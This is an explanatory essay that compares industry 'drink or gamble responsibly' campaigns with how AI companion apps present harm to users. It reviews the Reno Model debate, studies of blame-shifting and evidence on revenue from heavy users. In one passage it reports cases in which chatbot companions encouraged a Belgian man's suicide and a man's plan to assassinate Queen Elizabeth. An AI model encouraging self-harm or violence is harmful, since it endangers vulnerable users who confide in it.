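# What responsible gambling campaigns show about making users responsible for harm from AI companions

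## Responsible-use campaigns and AI companions: the background

Gambling and alcohol companies in many countries tell their customers to use their products responsibly. The advice appears at the bottom of betting advertisements, at the end of beer commercials and on the sleeves of football shirts, often next to a helpline number. In gambling, it is part of a wider policy called responsible gambling, under which companies give gamblers information and tools such as deposit limits, and expect them to control their own gambling. The makers of AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support, now face a question that gambling and alcohol companies have faced for decades, which is what follows from telling people to use a product responsibly when it harms some of them.

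Responsible-use slogans may reduce harm by getting people to follow their advice, or people may ignore them and the main effect may be on who gets blamed. Critics suspect the latter and regard the slogans as responsibility framing, which means presenting harm from a product mainly as the result of how individuals choose to use it. The history of the slogans gives some support to both views.

### Where the slogans came from

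Alcohol companies began promoting moderation early. Anheuser-Busch's *Responsible Drinking* dates the company's slogan "Budweiser Means Moderation" to more than a century ago. In the 1930s, after the United States repealed Prohibition, the whisky company Seagram ran advertisements promoting responsible drinking. The historian Lisa Jacobson argues that Seagram kept the meaning of moderation vague enough to include a lot of excessive drinking. Her *Consumer Reeducation and Industry Rehabilitation* presents the campaign as an early example of how Americans came to usually think about potentially harmful products in terms of individual responsibility.

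McCambridge, Garry and Room (2021), in *The Origins and Purposes of Alcohol Industry Social Aspects Organizations*, searched the internal papers that tobacco companies had to release after US lawsuits, and many of these papers also concern alcohol. They found that the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton advised the American distillers' trade body from 1950, shortly before the firm designed the cigarette makers' scientific programme. One of the trade body's objectives for 1959 to 1964 was to prevent "misconceptions suggesting that liquor is the cause of alcoholism". The papers are fragmentary and mostly American, but they record aims that the industry stated without expecting the public to read them.

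Public health agencies and charities, not the alcohol industry, started the modern "responsible drinking" campaign in the early 1970s, according to *Should I drink responsibly, safely or properly?* (Jones, Hall and Kypri, 2017). One of them was an alcoholism rehabilitation programme in Massachusetts, which had a campaign named "Decisions About Drinking". Governments liked the idea too. In 1981 the British health department published *Drinking Sensibly*, which discussed using tax to raise the price of alcohol but recommended more health education instead, according to *Alcohol, health education and changing notions of risk in Britain, 1980–1990*.

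Companies took up the language when they faced the threat of regulation. In 1979 the American drinks trade was fighting a proposal for health warnings on bottles. It formed a council of ten trade associations, which ran a public education campaign on drinking in pregnancy. Warning labels did not become law until 1988. McCambridge and colleagues also reprint the distillers' 1981 objectives for public service advertising, one of which was to clarify that "alcohol abuse rather than use" causes the problems.

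Anheuser-Busch launched the slogan "Know When to Say When" in the mid-1980s. Miller had "Think When You Drink" and Coors had "Drink Safely". DeJong, Atkin and Wallack (1992) report in *A Critical Analysis of “Moderation” Advertising Sponsored by the Beer Industry* that Anheuser-Busch spent $15 million on its campaign in 1990. That was a large sum by the standards of public health campaigns, but about 3% of the company's $459 million advertising budget. In 1989, the Roper Organization, a polling firm, had warned the industry that it would probably face severe restrictions unless it tackled drunk driving and similar problems.

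In Britain, Guinness led the big producers in setting up the Portman Group in 1989. An American equivalent, the Century Council, followed in 1991 with $40 million for its programmes. The Institute of Alcohol Studies' *The alcohol industry* (2020) describes how the Portman Group later spun off Drinkaware, an industry-funded charity that advises drinkers. *Food as harm reduction during a drinking session*, which compares drinking advice from bodies with and without industry funding, describes "responsible" drinking as a term now used almost only by the industry and its charities.

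Casinos took this up later. Caesars Entertainment (2019) dates its programme to 1989, when the company was still Harrah's, although that year's scheme concerned under-age gambling and drinking. Training for all staff on problem gambling followed in 1993, a national helpline in 1995 and a television campaign in 2002. Rivals and some insiders were sceptical. "Our own lawyers tried to block it," the executive in charge recalled in The Nevada Independent's *Once shunned by casino operators, responsible gaming campaign turns 25*.

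The American Gaming Association, the casinos' trade body, began its own campaign in 1998 and adopted a code of conduct in 2003. By then, responsible gambling was standard in the American industry. The Reno Model, an academic framework that based the policy on informed individual choice, appeared in 2004. The executives' stated motives were mixed. One former casino executive told the newspaper that whenever his company proposed a casino in a new town, problem gamblers lined up at the public meeting to tell their stories. He also said that people in trouble are "not good customers".

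Four bookmakers, William Hill, Ladbrokes, Coral and Paddy Power, founded the Senet Group in 2014 in response to public concern about gambling advertising. The group hired a London advertising agency that also had gambling clients, and in January 2015 it launched Britain's best-known responsible gambling slogan, "When the Fun Stops, Stop". The campaign cost £2 million, according to SBC News (2015). In *When the Fun Stops, Stop*, a study of the campaign's origins, van Schalkwyk, Maani and colleagues (2021) note that the first version printed the word "FUN" in larger type than the current one. The group rebalanced the lettering in June 2015. About 40% of British gambling companies displayed the message by 2018, and in 2020 the industry's main trade body took it over.

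Australian governments, by contrast, had long required or accepted "gamble responsibly" on betting advertisements, but from 30 March 2023 they replaced it for online betting with seven new lines, such as "Chances are you're about to lose." The Department of Social Services' *Consistent Gambling Messaging Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) explains that the old line gave no advice on safer gambling and implied that people who came to harm had been irresponsible. Western Australia announced its own switch in April 2025, according to the state department in charge (DLGSC, 2025).

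Industry paid for most of the famous slogans, often under threat of regulation, but health workers and governments wrote some of the early ones and believed in them. Knowing who wrote such a message is not enough to tell whether it is useful or cynical. It also helps to know what the company would lose if customers followed it.

### How the companies earn their money

A gambling company earns what its customers lose. The customer puts down a stake, and the company sets the odds so that it keeps a small part of the average stake, the house edge. A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, and a winning bet on a single number pays 35 times the stake. If the odds were fair it would pay 36 times. The difference gives the house an edge of 1/37, or 2.7%, and a player's expected loss follows from it:

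expected loss = stake × house edge × number of bets

Somebody who bets £10 a spin for 60 spins stakes £600 and loses about £16 on average. Any one player may finish ahead, but across thousands of players the company keeps close to that average share of the money staked. Its takings rise in proportion to how much people stake and how often, and an extra online spin costs the company almost nothing.

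An alcohol company's revenue also rises with consumption, though less steeply than a gambling company's, because customers can spend more by buying better bottles as well as by buying more of them. Each bottle also costs money to make, and the body limits how much a person can drink, whereas it sets no limit on how much a person can bet.

AI companion apps can make money in three ways, which reward heavy use differently. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so somebody who chats for six hours a day pays the same as somebody who chats for ten minutes, but costs the company more because every reply uses computing power. Heavy use by subscribers is therefore profitable only if it makes people more likely to subscribe or renew. In-app purchases, where users buy a virtual currency and spend it inside the app, are more like casino gambling because spending can keep rising. Advertising brings in more money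 when users spend more time in the app or open it more often. *Playing Games with My Heart*, an audit of five companion apps by Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), found that HiWaifu, an app for chatting with anime characters, plays a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opens a chat.

Many companies mix these methods. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* describes Replika as leaning towards subscriptions. In August 2026, AppGoblin's *Character AI* listed Character.AI's iPhone app as free, with advertisements and in-app purchases.

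### Heavy users and harmed users

A company that depends on its heaviest users for revenue does not necessarily depend on the users it harms, though the two claims are easily confused. A heavy user is someone near the top of the distribution of spending or time, whether or not the use does harm, while a harmed user is someone who is harmed by use, whether heavy or light.

Suppose a betting site has three customers. A surgeon loses £12,000 a year at blackjack, can afford it and enjoys it. A care worker loses £900 a year of his rent money and hides it from his partner. A shopkeeper loses £15,000 a year, most of it borrowed. The site takes £27,900 in all, with 97% coming from the heavy users (the surgeon and the shopkeeper) and 57% from the harmed users (the care worker and the shopkeeper).

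Researchers need a way to find the care worker, whom spending records would miss, and for gambling the usual instrument is the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). It consists of nine questions about the past 12 months, for instance whether the person has bet more than they could really afford to lose. Each answer scores from 0 for "never" to 3 for "almost always", so totals run from 0 to 27. The Gambling Commission's *Exploring the relationship between gambling activities and Problem Gambling Severity Index scores* (2025) gives the British regulator's reading of the totals:

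| PGSI score | Category | What it indicates |
|--|--|--|
| 0 | No reported problems | None of the nine symptoms or consequences, even if the person gambles heavily |
| 1–2 | Low risk | Adverse consequences unlikely |
| 3–7 | Moderate risk | Adverse consequences possible |
| 8 or more | Problem gambling | Adverse consequences, and perhaps loss of control |

None of the questions is about how much money the person spent. The surgeon could score 0. A score of 8 can occur at any level of gambling, although the Commission adds that heavy gambling is likely at that score.

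Gamblers who score below the cut-off of 8 are harmed too. A study in the Australian state of Victoria in 2018–19 found that 70% of the harms gamblers reported fell on people outside the high-risk or "problem" category, as Marko, Thomas and colleagues (2022) note in *Gamblers’ perceptions of responsibility for gambling harm*. Their smaller harms add up because there are many more of them. The Victorian study also found that another person's gambling had harmed 6.1% of the state's adults, a group that counts of harmed users leave out.

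Risk also varies by product, not just by how much somebody gambles. In the Gambling Commission's survey, the odds of scoring 8 or more were 14.7 times as high for people who played online slots as for gamblers who did not. Adjusting for how often people gambled and on how many other activities reduced that figure to 3.7. The same adjustment reduced the figure for online sports betting from 4.2 to about 1, which means little or no difference. Heavy involvement therefore accounts for much of the association, but not all of it for slots. This kind of survey cannot show whether slots cause gambling problems or attract people who already have them.

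The same distinction applies to chatbots, with time spent rather than money spent. One person may talk to a companion every evening and benefit from it, while another may open the app only twice, in a crisis, and get a dangerous reply.

### AI companions and their users

Companion apps vary in how many partners they offer, from one to thousands. Replika gives each user a single character to customise, which appears as an animated figure in its own room. It gained half a million downloads in April 2020, during the first pandemic lockdowns. Character.AI lets users create characters and chat with those made by others. It had roughly 20 million monthly users, according to Sacra, and announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had entered bankruptcy proceedings. The Chinese company MiniMax runs a similar service, called Xingye in China and Talkie abroad.

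General chatbots matter too, because people confide in ChatGPT without installing a companion app. The two kinds of product are also becoming harder to tell apart. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, for example, added companion avatars in July 2025, according to the venture capital firm a16z.

The market for dedicated companion apps is young, and its revenue is still small. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 16 active apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025. By that July, people had downloaded such apps 220 million times from the Apple and Google stores, and the apps had earned $82 million in the first half of the year, according to data from the analytics firm Appfigures reported by Appetizer Mobile (2025). By comparison, American commercial gambling took in $60.4 billion in 2022. The download count overstates the number of users, since one person can install several apps, and the revenue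 figure excludes general chatbots.

Estimates of how many people have an AI companion depend heavily on the question asked. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, 72% had used one at least once and 52% were regular users. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 young people in several parts of the world, and 33% said they had an AI companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*); about 93% also had at least one strong in-person friendship. Among American adults who use the internet, 27% have significant emotional or social engagement with AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026). In a global survey from June 2025, 70.5% reported using AI for emotional support.

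These numbers differ mainly because they measure different things, from a single try to an ongoing relationship. Almost half of Americans aged 9 to 12 have tried a chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), although the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13.

### What "the same pattern" means

Anybody who says that AI companion companies follow the same pattern as gambling companies is making three claims at once:

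1. **Responsibility.** The company presents harm mainly as the result of how individuals choose to use its product.
2. **Revenue.** The company depends on heavy users for a large part of its income.
3. **Design.** The company builds the product to keep people using it, for longer or more often than they would otherwise choose.

One of these claims can be true of a business without the others. A car maker may urge its customers to drive responsibly, but it earns nothing extra from reckless driving. A gym with a flat membership fee profits most from members who never turn up. A thriller writer works hard to keep readers up past midnight but earns nothing more when they stay up, because they have already bought the book.

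Critics of gambling object to a combination of three things: a company asks its customers for restraint, it would lose much of its income if its heaviest gamblers showed any, and its product makes restraint harder. If only one or two of these are true of an AI companion company, the comparison is weaker and the remedy may be different.

Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers can check the claim about responsibility against a company's terms of service, safety notices and court filings. They can test the claim about design by auditing the apps or running experiments on their users. The claim about revenue needs payment records broken down by customer, which few outsiders see. Because this claim concerns heavy users, even good payment records would not be enough to show that a company profits from harm. A critic would also have to find out how many of its best customers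 resemble the shopkeeper and how many resemble the surgeon.

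## The case for informed choice

The best-known defence of responsible gambling is the Reno Model, which the gambling researchers Alex Blaszczynski, Robert Ladouceur and Howard Shaffer (2004) set out in *A science-based framework for responsible gambling*. They accept that gambling seriously harms some people, but hold that most people can gamble safely, that gambling brings benefits, and that the final decision to gamble belongs to the individual, who needs good information to make it. They argue that governments and companies should inform players, keep games fair and help those who get into trouble, while interfering with everyone else as little as possible.

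### The argument and its premises

Across the 2004 framework and its authors' later papers, the argument rests on six premises:

1. Adults may take risks with their own money and time, provided they know what the risks are. (Moral)
2. Most gamblers come to no harm, and serious harm falls on a small group. (Empirical)
3. Accurate information about odds and dangers improves people's decisions. (Empirical)
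4. People who struggle to control their gambling will use voluntary tools and treatment if these are on offer. (Empirical)
5. Governments and companies owe players honest games, accurate information and help. (Moral)
6. Restrictions on everybody burden a majority who do not need them, and sometimes backfire. (Empirical, plus a moral judgement that the burden is unfair)

The conclusion is that an informed player should decide whether to gamble and how much.

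The right to take risks comes from medical ethics. In *Extending the RENO Model*, Shaffer, Ladouceur and colleagues (2015) compare the gambler to a volunteer in a medical study, who hears about the risks and benefits, shows that they understand them and then decides. They even object to a rule in some self-exclusion programmes, which bar gamblers at their own request. The rule requires applicants to sign a declaration that they are disordered gamblers, which Shaffer and colleagues say takes away people's say in how others classify them.

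Critics often read the model as blaming the gambler. Shaffer, Ladouceur and Blaszczynski (2020), in *Gambling Control and Public Health*, reply that the critics confuse making a decision with being responsible for everything that follows. They have no doubt that the individual makes the decision ("if not the individual, who then makes the decision?"), but they divide responsibility among players, companies, health services, community groups and governments. They also argue that a state that limits gambling for people's own good would have no obvious place to stop, since sugar, salt, shopping and video games can all do harm in excess.

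Economists and libertarians reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. *An Economic and Social Review of Gambling in Great Britain* argues that when many people keep buying something without signs of harm or regret, this suggests they benefit from it, possibly a great deal. It also counts serious harm to a minority as a cost. *Gambling America* (Calvert, 1999), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, adds that government intervention has its own risks. The UK government uses some of the same language in *High stakes*, its 2023 plan for gambling reform, which aims to balance "consumer freedoms and choice" against protection from harm.

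### How small is the harmed group?

In *Potential sources of bias in the reporting and interpretation of gambling research*, Delfabbro, King and Blaszczynski (2020) estimate that around 1% of adults are problem gamblers at any one time, and note that not all of them suffer significant harm. They also estimate that at least 90% of people who try gambling do it at healthy levels. They reject comparisons with tobacco mainly for this reason, since cigarettes contain carcinogens that affect every smoker, while bingo and lotteries have little association with harm.

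The trend over time also supports the defence. *Gambling Control and Public Health* reports that the share of people in the United States with a gambling disorder has stayed at about 0.6% since the mid-1970s, although gambling expanded dramatically. If exposure were enough to cause addiction, the rate should have risen too. The paper attributes the stable rate to populations adapting once the novelty wears off. Most people who develop the disorder also had an earlier mental health problem.

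Much depends on which population a percentage describes. Delfabbro and colleagues accuse other researchers of "denominator neglect", for example when they turn a small percentage of teenagers into an alarming headcount. But their own figures can also be used against them. They report that about 3% of Australians play electronic gambling machines every week, and that 15–20% of those players are likely to have problems:

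3% × 15–20% = 0.45–0.6% of the population

These problems are therefore rare among Australians overall but common among regular machine players. The argument is strong against restrictions on lotteries and bingo, but much weaker against restrictions on machines, because a large share of the people they would burden already have gambling problems. The 1% figure also excludes gamblers below the cut-off for problem gambling, who reported most of the harms in the Victorian study.

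Shaffer and colleagues' example of a restriction that backfires is mandatory precommitment, which requires all players to set in advance the most they are prepared to lose. Some gamblers chose a limit above their normal spending in case they needed it. Shaffer and colleagues speculate that others might get annoyed and move to a less safe place to gamble. They compare measures aimed at every player to giving everyone statins, whatever their blood tests show. The precommitment example counts only against limits that players set themselves, since a low legal maximum would stop them from choosing a high one.

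### The tools and how many people use them

A group of eight researchers that included all three Reno authors met in Boston in 2009 to agree on the minimum that a responsible gambling programme should contain. Their list, in Blaszczynski, Collins and colleagues (2011), *Responsible Gambling*, includes four tools that are now common:

- **Deposit limits.** An online customer fixes the most that they can pay into their account in, say, a week, and the site refuses anything above it.
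- **Self-exclusion.** A gambler asks a company to refuse their custom. The authors of *Self-exclusion* (2007), who built on the Reno Model, regard it as a barrier that reduces harm and also as a way into treatment.
- **Odds disclosure.** The company publishes the chances of winning or the average payout of each machine.
- **Staff training.** Employees learn to recognise customers who show signs of trouble and to refer them to counselling.

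American standards for online gambling now include similar measures. The National Council on Problem Gambling's standards contain 39 policies on nine topics, including staff training and support for informed decisions (NCPG, 2023).

Odds disclosure is hard to get right, because an accurate figure can still mislead a player who does not know how to use it. A machine with an average payout of 90% keeps, on average, 10p of every £1 staked. A player who starts with £20 may therefore expect to leave with about £18. But players usually stake their winnings again, and somebody who puts the whole sum through the machine ten times can expect to have 20 × 0.9¹⁰, or about £7, left.

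Blaszczynski and colleagues also want measures that companies like less, such as banning near-misses (losing results that look almost like wins) and keeping cash machines off the gambling floor. They argue that companies must not exploit customers or develop products designed to encourage excessive gambling, and that players take on the burden of gambling responsibly only once they have proper information. On these terms, a company that prints "gamble responsibly" on a machine full of near-misses has not met its own obligations.

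Few customers use the voluntary tools. The available counts are several years old and cover different groups:

| Group | Tool | Share using it |
|--|--|--|
| 200,000 active customers of one Australian site | Deposit limit | 0.8% |
| The same customers | Self-exclusion | 0.45% |
| Users of a European site | Limits they set on their own spending | 1.2% |
| Users of another European site | A tool built closely into the site | 13%, regularly |
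| Moderate- and high-risk gamblers in British Columbia | The province's self-exclusion programme | About 5% |

Defenders can fairly reply that most customers don't need a limit, so low uptake among all customers proves little. The British Columbia figure is therefore the most informative, because it concerns people at risk, about 95% of whom had not enrolled in self-exclusion. Self-exclusion is a drastic step, and a milder measure may suit some moderate-risk gamblers better, but the figure gives little support to the idea that people in difficulty will come forward. The 13% figure does suggest that design can raise uptake.

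Problem gamblers, who most need the tools, may like them least. *An Integrative Review of Transparency for Safer Gambling* (Wang, Bush-Evans and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which problem gamblers had worse experiences with the tools than other customers did, and were more inclined to leave a site that showed them too many. The review also notes that some regulators and companies now prefer "safer gambling" to "responsible gambling". The newer term puts more of the duty on the company, though many people use the two interchangeably.

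The researchers who proposed the Reno model have themselves conceded that it originally paid too little attention to people whose capacity to decide is impaired, for instance by mania, dementia or medication for Parkinson's disease, and they agree that such players need extra protection. The problem may extend beyond these players. *Facilitating Awareness and Informed Choice in Gambling* (Parke, Harris and colleagues, 2014), which Blaszczynski co-wrote, reports that a large proportion of people become less aware of their own behaviour while they gamble, so a player who is well informed at the start may be much less so an hour later.

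Blaszczynski and colleagues also conceded in 2011 that there was no agreed body of evidence that responsible gambling measures prevent or reduce harm. They recommended the measures as a starting point and asked for proper evaluation. The premise that information improves decisions therefore needs support from trials, including trials of the messages.

### The same argument for AI companions

Defenders of AI companions can make nearly the same argument. They can say that adults who talk to a companion know it is a program, that many find it helpful, and that rules for millions of users should not be based on a few tragedies.

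The claim that users know what they are doing has some support. Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* that talking to a chatbot is a kind of make-believe, like reading a novel. A reader can cry over a character without believing the character exists. One woman compared her chatbot relationship to reading romance books. Another, a 28-year-old called Ayrin, had set up ChatGPT as her boyfriend. She did not believe he was real but said that "the effects that he has on my life are real". Character.AI encourages this understanding with a notice, placed where users type their messages, that "everything Characters say is made up."

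Users learn less from the notice that a character is fictional than gamblers learn from published odds. Most users seem to know that already, and the notice doesn't cover how likely they are to become dependent on the character or what it may say to someone in a crisis. A casino can calculate the house edge of a roulette wheel to several decimal places, but a companion's maker has no single figure to disclose, because the companion's replies depend heavily on what each user types.

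Some of the evidence of benefit comes from accounts like Ayrin's. People describe using companions to cope with loneliness or to vent, and one person who talked to a chatbot imitation of a dead man wanted him back "for a little conversation". These accounts show that some adults value the product for reasons they can explain. However, they come from people who chose to talk about their experiences, so they cannot show how common such experiences are. Gallup found that nearly all young people with an AI companion also had a strong in-person friendship. This is evidence against the view that users have nobody else to talk to, though it does not show that the companion helped them.

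The argument that tragedies involving AI companions are rare parallels the argument from the 1% figure in gambling. Voinea and colleagues begin with three cases: the suicide of a Belgian man after a chatbot encouraged it, the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, and a man's plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth, which his companion encouraged. They also quote the journalist Kevin Roose's summary of the opposing view, that blaming AI companies is "a moral panic based on shaky evidence". With millions of people using Character.AI each month, a handful of deaths would be consistent with a very low risk per user. But gambling researchers got their figure of about 1% by surveying whole populations. News reports and lawsuits cannot provide such a rate, because they include only the cases that came to light. Setzer was also a teenager, so an argument about the rights of adults does not apply to him.

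Voluntary controls fit the argument for informed choice well. A break reminder tells users how long they have been chatting or suggests that they pause, but leaves them free to carry on. It is weaker than a deposit limit, which holds gamblers to a decision they made in a calmer moment.

Voinea and colleagues accept that users know chatbots are not real, but still hold companies morally responsible for foreseeable harm. They argue that a company keeps some control over its chatbot after release, can monitor how people use it, and designs it to blur the line between fiction and reality. The Reno authors would have to take this argument seriously because they also insist that a user's free decision does not cancel the company's duties.

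### Does it matter who pays for the argument?

All three Reno authors have taken money from gambling companies. Ladouceur's funders include the national lotteries of Britain, France and Belgium. Blaszczynski's include the bookmaker Sportsbet and Aristocrat, which makes gambling machines. Shaffer's research division at Harvard has received money from the betting companies DraftKings and GVC, as well as from the US National Institutes of Health. *Gambling Control and Public Health* lists these payments at length and then declares that the authors have no conflict of interest. Hancock and Smith (2017), in *Critiquing the Reno Model I-IV*, argue that the model gave governments a justification for weak regulation, which is what one would expect the industry to want.

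*Gambling Research and Industry Funding* (Collins, Shaffer and colleagues, 2019), written by the same three authors and two colleagues, answers the charge. It argues that readers should judge all research by the same tests: whether the evidence is sound, whether the conclusions follow, whether the researchers treated other explanations fairly and whether the ethical reasoning holds up. It adds that governments have interests too, since they collect gambling taxes and like research that supports their policies. One of the five recalls that the European Commission told him to gather only evidence in favour of a policy it had already chosen, and the project collapsed.

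They also cite two analyses led by Ladouceur, one of 26 papers on responsible gambling and one of 720 gambling studies published between 2008 and 2018. Neither found that industry-funded studies differed from the rest. This is useful evidence against the claim that funded researchers do shoddy work, though 26 papers is a small sample and Ladouceur is one of the researchers under suspicion. It is weaker evidence against a subtler bias, in which companies fund research on some questions and not others.

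Collins and colleagues themselves provide some support for that worry. One of them was told to change his advice to a government committee or lose the funding for an educational organisation he ran. He thinks he may have met no other interference because nobody asked him to do projects with unwelcome results, or because he turned such projects down. His example of such a result is that fast machines with big prizes are much less safe when spread across many small venues than when grouped in a few large ones.

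Someone with a financial interest can still make a good argument. Anyone can think through whether adults should be allowed to take informed risks with their own money, and Ladouceur's lottery funding doesn't affect the answer. Funding matters more when readers have to take somebody's word for something, such as which studies a company chose not to pay for or what its customer records contain. Readers have to take an AI company's word that few of its users come to harm, because the company holds the records that could confirm or refute the claim.

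## The case that responsibility messages shift blame

Public health critics of responsible gambling object to companies answering harm mainly by telling customers to control themselves. Advice to gamble responsibly suggests that people who were harmed ignored it, so their losses look like a failure of self-control. This draws attention to the gambler's habits and away from the machine, the odds and the advertising. A government under pressure to act can point to the slogans, helplines and self-exclusion schemes that companies already run instead of regulating the product. Gamblers in trouble blame themselves, hide what is happening and seek help late.

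Researchers have fairly good evidence that gamblers blame themselves and one another, but much less evidence that this way of talking leads to weaker laws.

### Two views of gambling harm

Hancock and Smith made this argument in detail in their 2017 critique of the Reno Model. They compared the ideas in four papers, published by the model's authors and collaborators between 2004 and 2015, with tactics that companies use to avoid regulation. The tactics they matched to the papers were shaping the research, offering voluntary codes and treatment programmes in place of laws, and saying that there is not enough evidence for reform. One of the papers, which began as a report for Australia's main gambling industry body, attributed gambling more than intended to poor or ill-informed decisions.

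Hancock and Smith accept that gamblers bear responsibility for what they do. But they argue that there are problem products and problem business practices as well as problem gamblers, and that informing players does nothing about these. They want companies to have a duty of care, with independent research and outside enforcement. Their reading of the Reno papers shows that much in them suited the industry, but it cannot show that any government regulated more weakly because of them. Some demands in the Reno papers, such as a ban on near-misses, would also have cost companies money.

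Charles Livingstone, an Australian gambling researcher who has criticised the model on similar grounds, presents the disagreement as a contrast between two paradigms:

| | Responsible consumption | Public health |
|--|--|--|
| Focus | The problem gambler | Harm across the whole population |
| Idea of freedom | Freedom to choose | Freedom from harmful products |
| Typical measures | Education, signs, counselling, self-exclusion | Limits on availability, price, product design and marketing |
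| Main effort | Treatment | Prevention and early help, as well as treatment |
| Oversight | Mostly self-regulation | Specific rules, with enforcement |

Livingstone rates the evidence for the usual responsible-consumption measures as modest or poor. He rates the evidence for public health measures higher, but much of it comes from comparable fields and needs adapting to gambling. The two categories also overlap. He counts limits that gamblers set in advance as a public health measure, but the researchers behind the Reno model recommend them too, as long as they are voluntary.

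### Whom gamblers blame

In a 2022 survey, Marko and colleagues asked 363 regular gamblers in New South Wales and Victoria what causes gambling harm and what could prevent it. The questions were open-ended and did not mention responsibility, because the researchers wanted to see whether people would raise it themselves, and most did. They wrote that gamblers should "know when to stop", "set limits" and "gamble responsibly", phrases close to the wording of Australian campaigns. Some blamed harm on greed or weak will. A 67-year-old man wrote, "You cannot stop dumb people from doing dumb things." The most common explanation for harm was addiction, but many who gave it still thought an addicted gambler had a duty to get help.

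These gamblers talk about harm much as the companies do, but the survey had no comparison group from somewhere without such slogans, so we can't tell whether they learned this from the companies. Psychologists have long found that people overrate character and underrate circumstances when they explain what others do, so many of these gamblers might have blamed the individual anyway. A slogan may be more persuasive because it agrees with what people already tend to think, but that also makes its separate effect harder to measure.

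For *The impact of responsible gambling framing on people with lived experience*, Marko, Thomas and colleagues (2023) interviewed 15 Australians harmed by their own gambling and six women harmed by a relative's. Each interview lasted about an hour. Most of the gamblers had tried to take responsibility by setting limits, excluding themselves from gambling or seeking counselling. When this failed, some blamed themselves. They described themselves and others like them as "absolute losers" and "liars and cheaters". Some hid their gambling or withdrew from friends, and a few had contemplated suicide.

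The relatives felt responsible too. One woman lent her brother money, saying that $10,000 was nothing if it kept him safe. Another recalled adults telling her as a child to convince her mother that the gambling had to stop. A third could no longer get a mortgage because of debts from her marriage to a gambler. The Reno model is meant to share responsibility widely, but in these families much of it fell on whoever lived with the gambler.

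One interview shows how people who use a voluntary tool can still be blamed when it fails. A 69-year-old woman had signed up for self-exclusion, then went into a venue several times without anybody stopping her. When she complained, staff told her, "it's still your responsibility not to go in there."

The claim that self-blame makes people seek help late has less support. Shame led some interviewees to keep quiet, which would plausibly delay help, but the researchers did not measure how long anybody waited. Interviewees also had trouble with the services themselves. A man of 40 said, "I have more chance of winning than I do getting help." Interviewees described services that were slow, short of money or unfamiliar with gambling, and better slogans would not have fixed those problems.

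Many of the interviewees also thought the slogans were ridiculous, calling them "pathetic" and "a load of rubbish", and one said that gamblers on internet forums treat them as a joke. People who laugh at a slogan probably didn't get their self-blame directly from it. The critics make a stronger case when they trace self-blame to the wider idea that gambling is a simple matter of choice, which the interviewees also heard from relatives who told them to "just stop". But gambling was considered shameful long before "gamble responsibly" appeared in advertisements, so some of this shame would remain without the slogans.

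The sample was small, and everyone in it had suffered harm connected with housing, so these were serious cases. The researchers found some participants through advocacy groups and their own contacts. Both studies openly take a critical public health position, and the 2022 paper cites the view that critical researchers should not try to be value-free. That stance is a reason for a little caution about the findings, as industry funding would be.

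### What the companies wanted

Studies of company documents and campaigns are better at showing motive. One example is the American distillers' papers that McCambridge and colleagues found. For tobacco, the 2023 interview study cites Friedman and colleagues (2015) on how cigarette makers used personal responsibility in publicity and in court, where a smoker's free choice is a defence against paying damages. It also cites Henriksen and colleagues (2006), who found that the tobacco industry's prevention programmes did more to improve the industry's image than to change smoking. In gambling, van Schalkwyk and colleagues concluded that the wording of the "When the Fun Stops, Stop" campaign may make harm look like the problem of a minority.

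Industries that sell nothing addictive have done the same. The economist George Loewenstein gives two examples in an interview, *Why Climate Change and the Obesity Epidemic Are Not Your Fault* (Bittel). British Petroleum came up with the "carbon footprint", which invites people to count their own emissions. Drinks and packaging companies were behind the Keep America Beautiful campaign, which used the line "People start pollution; people can stop it", because they wanted to avoid laws on returnable bottles.

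These examples make it hard to believe that companies choose such messages only out of concern for their customers. But documents about a campaign's purpose are weak evidence of its effect, since companies also pay for advertisements that don't sell anything.

### Fixing the person or the system

Loewenstein and the psychologist Nick Chater spent about two decades designing measures to help individuals make better choices, and both advised the British government's "Nudge Unit", but they later decided that this had been a mistake. In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2023) distinguish i-frame policies, which help individuals do better under the existing rules, from s-frame policies, which change the rules. In gambling, a pop-up reminder would be an i-frame measure and a legal maximum stake an s-frame one. Science Friday, an American radio programme, used "when the fun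 stops, stop" as an example in introducing an interview with Chater about their later book, *It's on You*.

They argue that i-frame measures do little, citing an analysis of 126 trials run by two American nudge units, covering 23 million people, in which the average effect was 1.4 percentage points. The average in academic journals was 8.7 points, mostly because large effects are more likely to be published. More relevant here, they also argue that attention to individual measures crowds out support for stronger ones, partly because people treat responsibility as a fixed sum, so the more they blame the individual, the less they blame everyone else.

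The experiments on this mostly concern climate policy. In 2019 Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein asked Americans whether they would support a carbon tax, and offered some of them a "green nudge" as well, which would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. TABLE, which summarises research on food and the environment, gives the results:

| Survey | Support for the tax, no nudge available | Support for the tax, nudge available |
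|--|--|--|
| First survey | 70% | 55% |
| Replication | 72% | 63% |
| Replication, stressing the tax's costs | 46% | 38% |

The fall in the first replication was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), and the fall in the version about costs wasn't significant either, but all three results were in the same direction. In another study, the effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve.

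*Costly Distractions*, by Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, reports later experiments on finance and health as well as climate. People who had just read about individual measures proposed more of them when asked for ideas, and put more of the responsibility on individuals. In an experiment in Japan, households randomly assigned to list their energy-saving actions became less supportive of a carbon tax.

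Other researchers have looked for crowding out and failed to find it. Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, showed different mixes of individual and systemic policies to 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students. They then ran a stricter test on 624 members of the Australian public, who saw only individual policies, only systemic ones or a science quiz. What participants saw made no significant difference to their support for systemic policies or to how much responsibility they gave the government. Consistent with crowding out, Australians who said they encountered more individual measures in daily life were slightly less supportive of climate policy. But this was a correlation, and the same people were less likely to think that individual measures could replace systemic ones.

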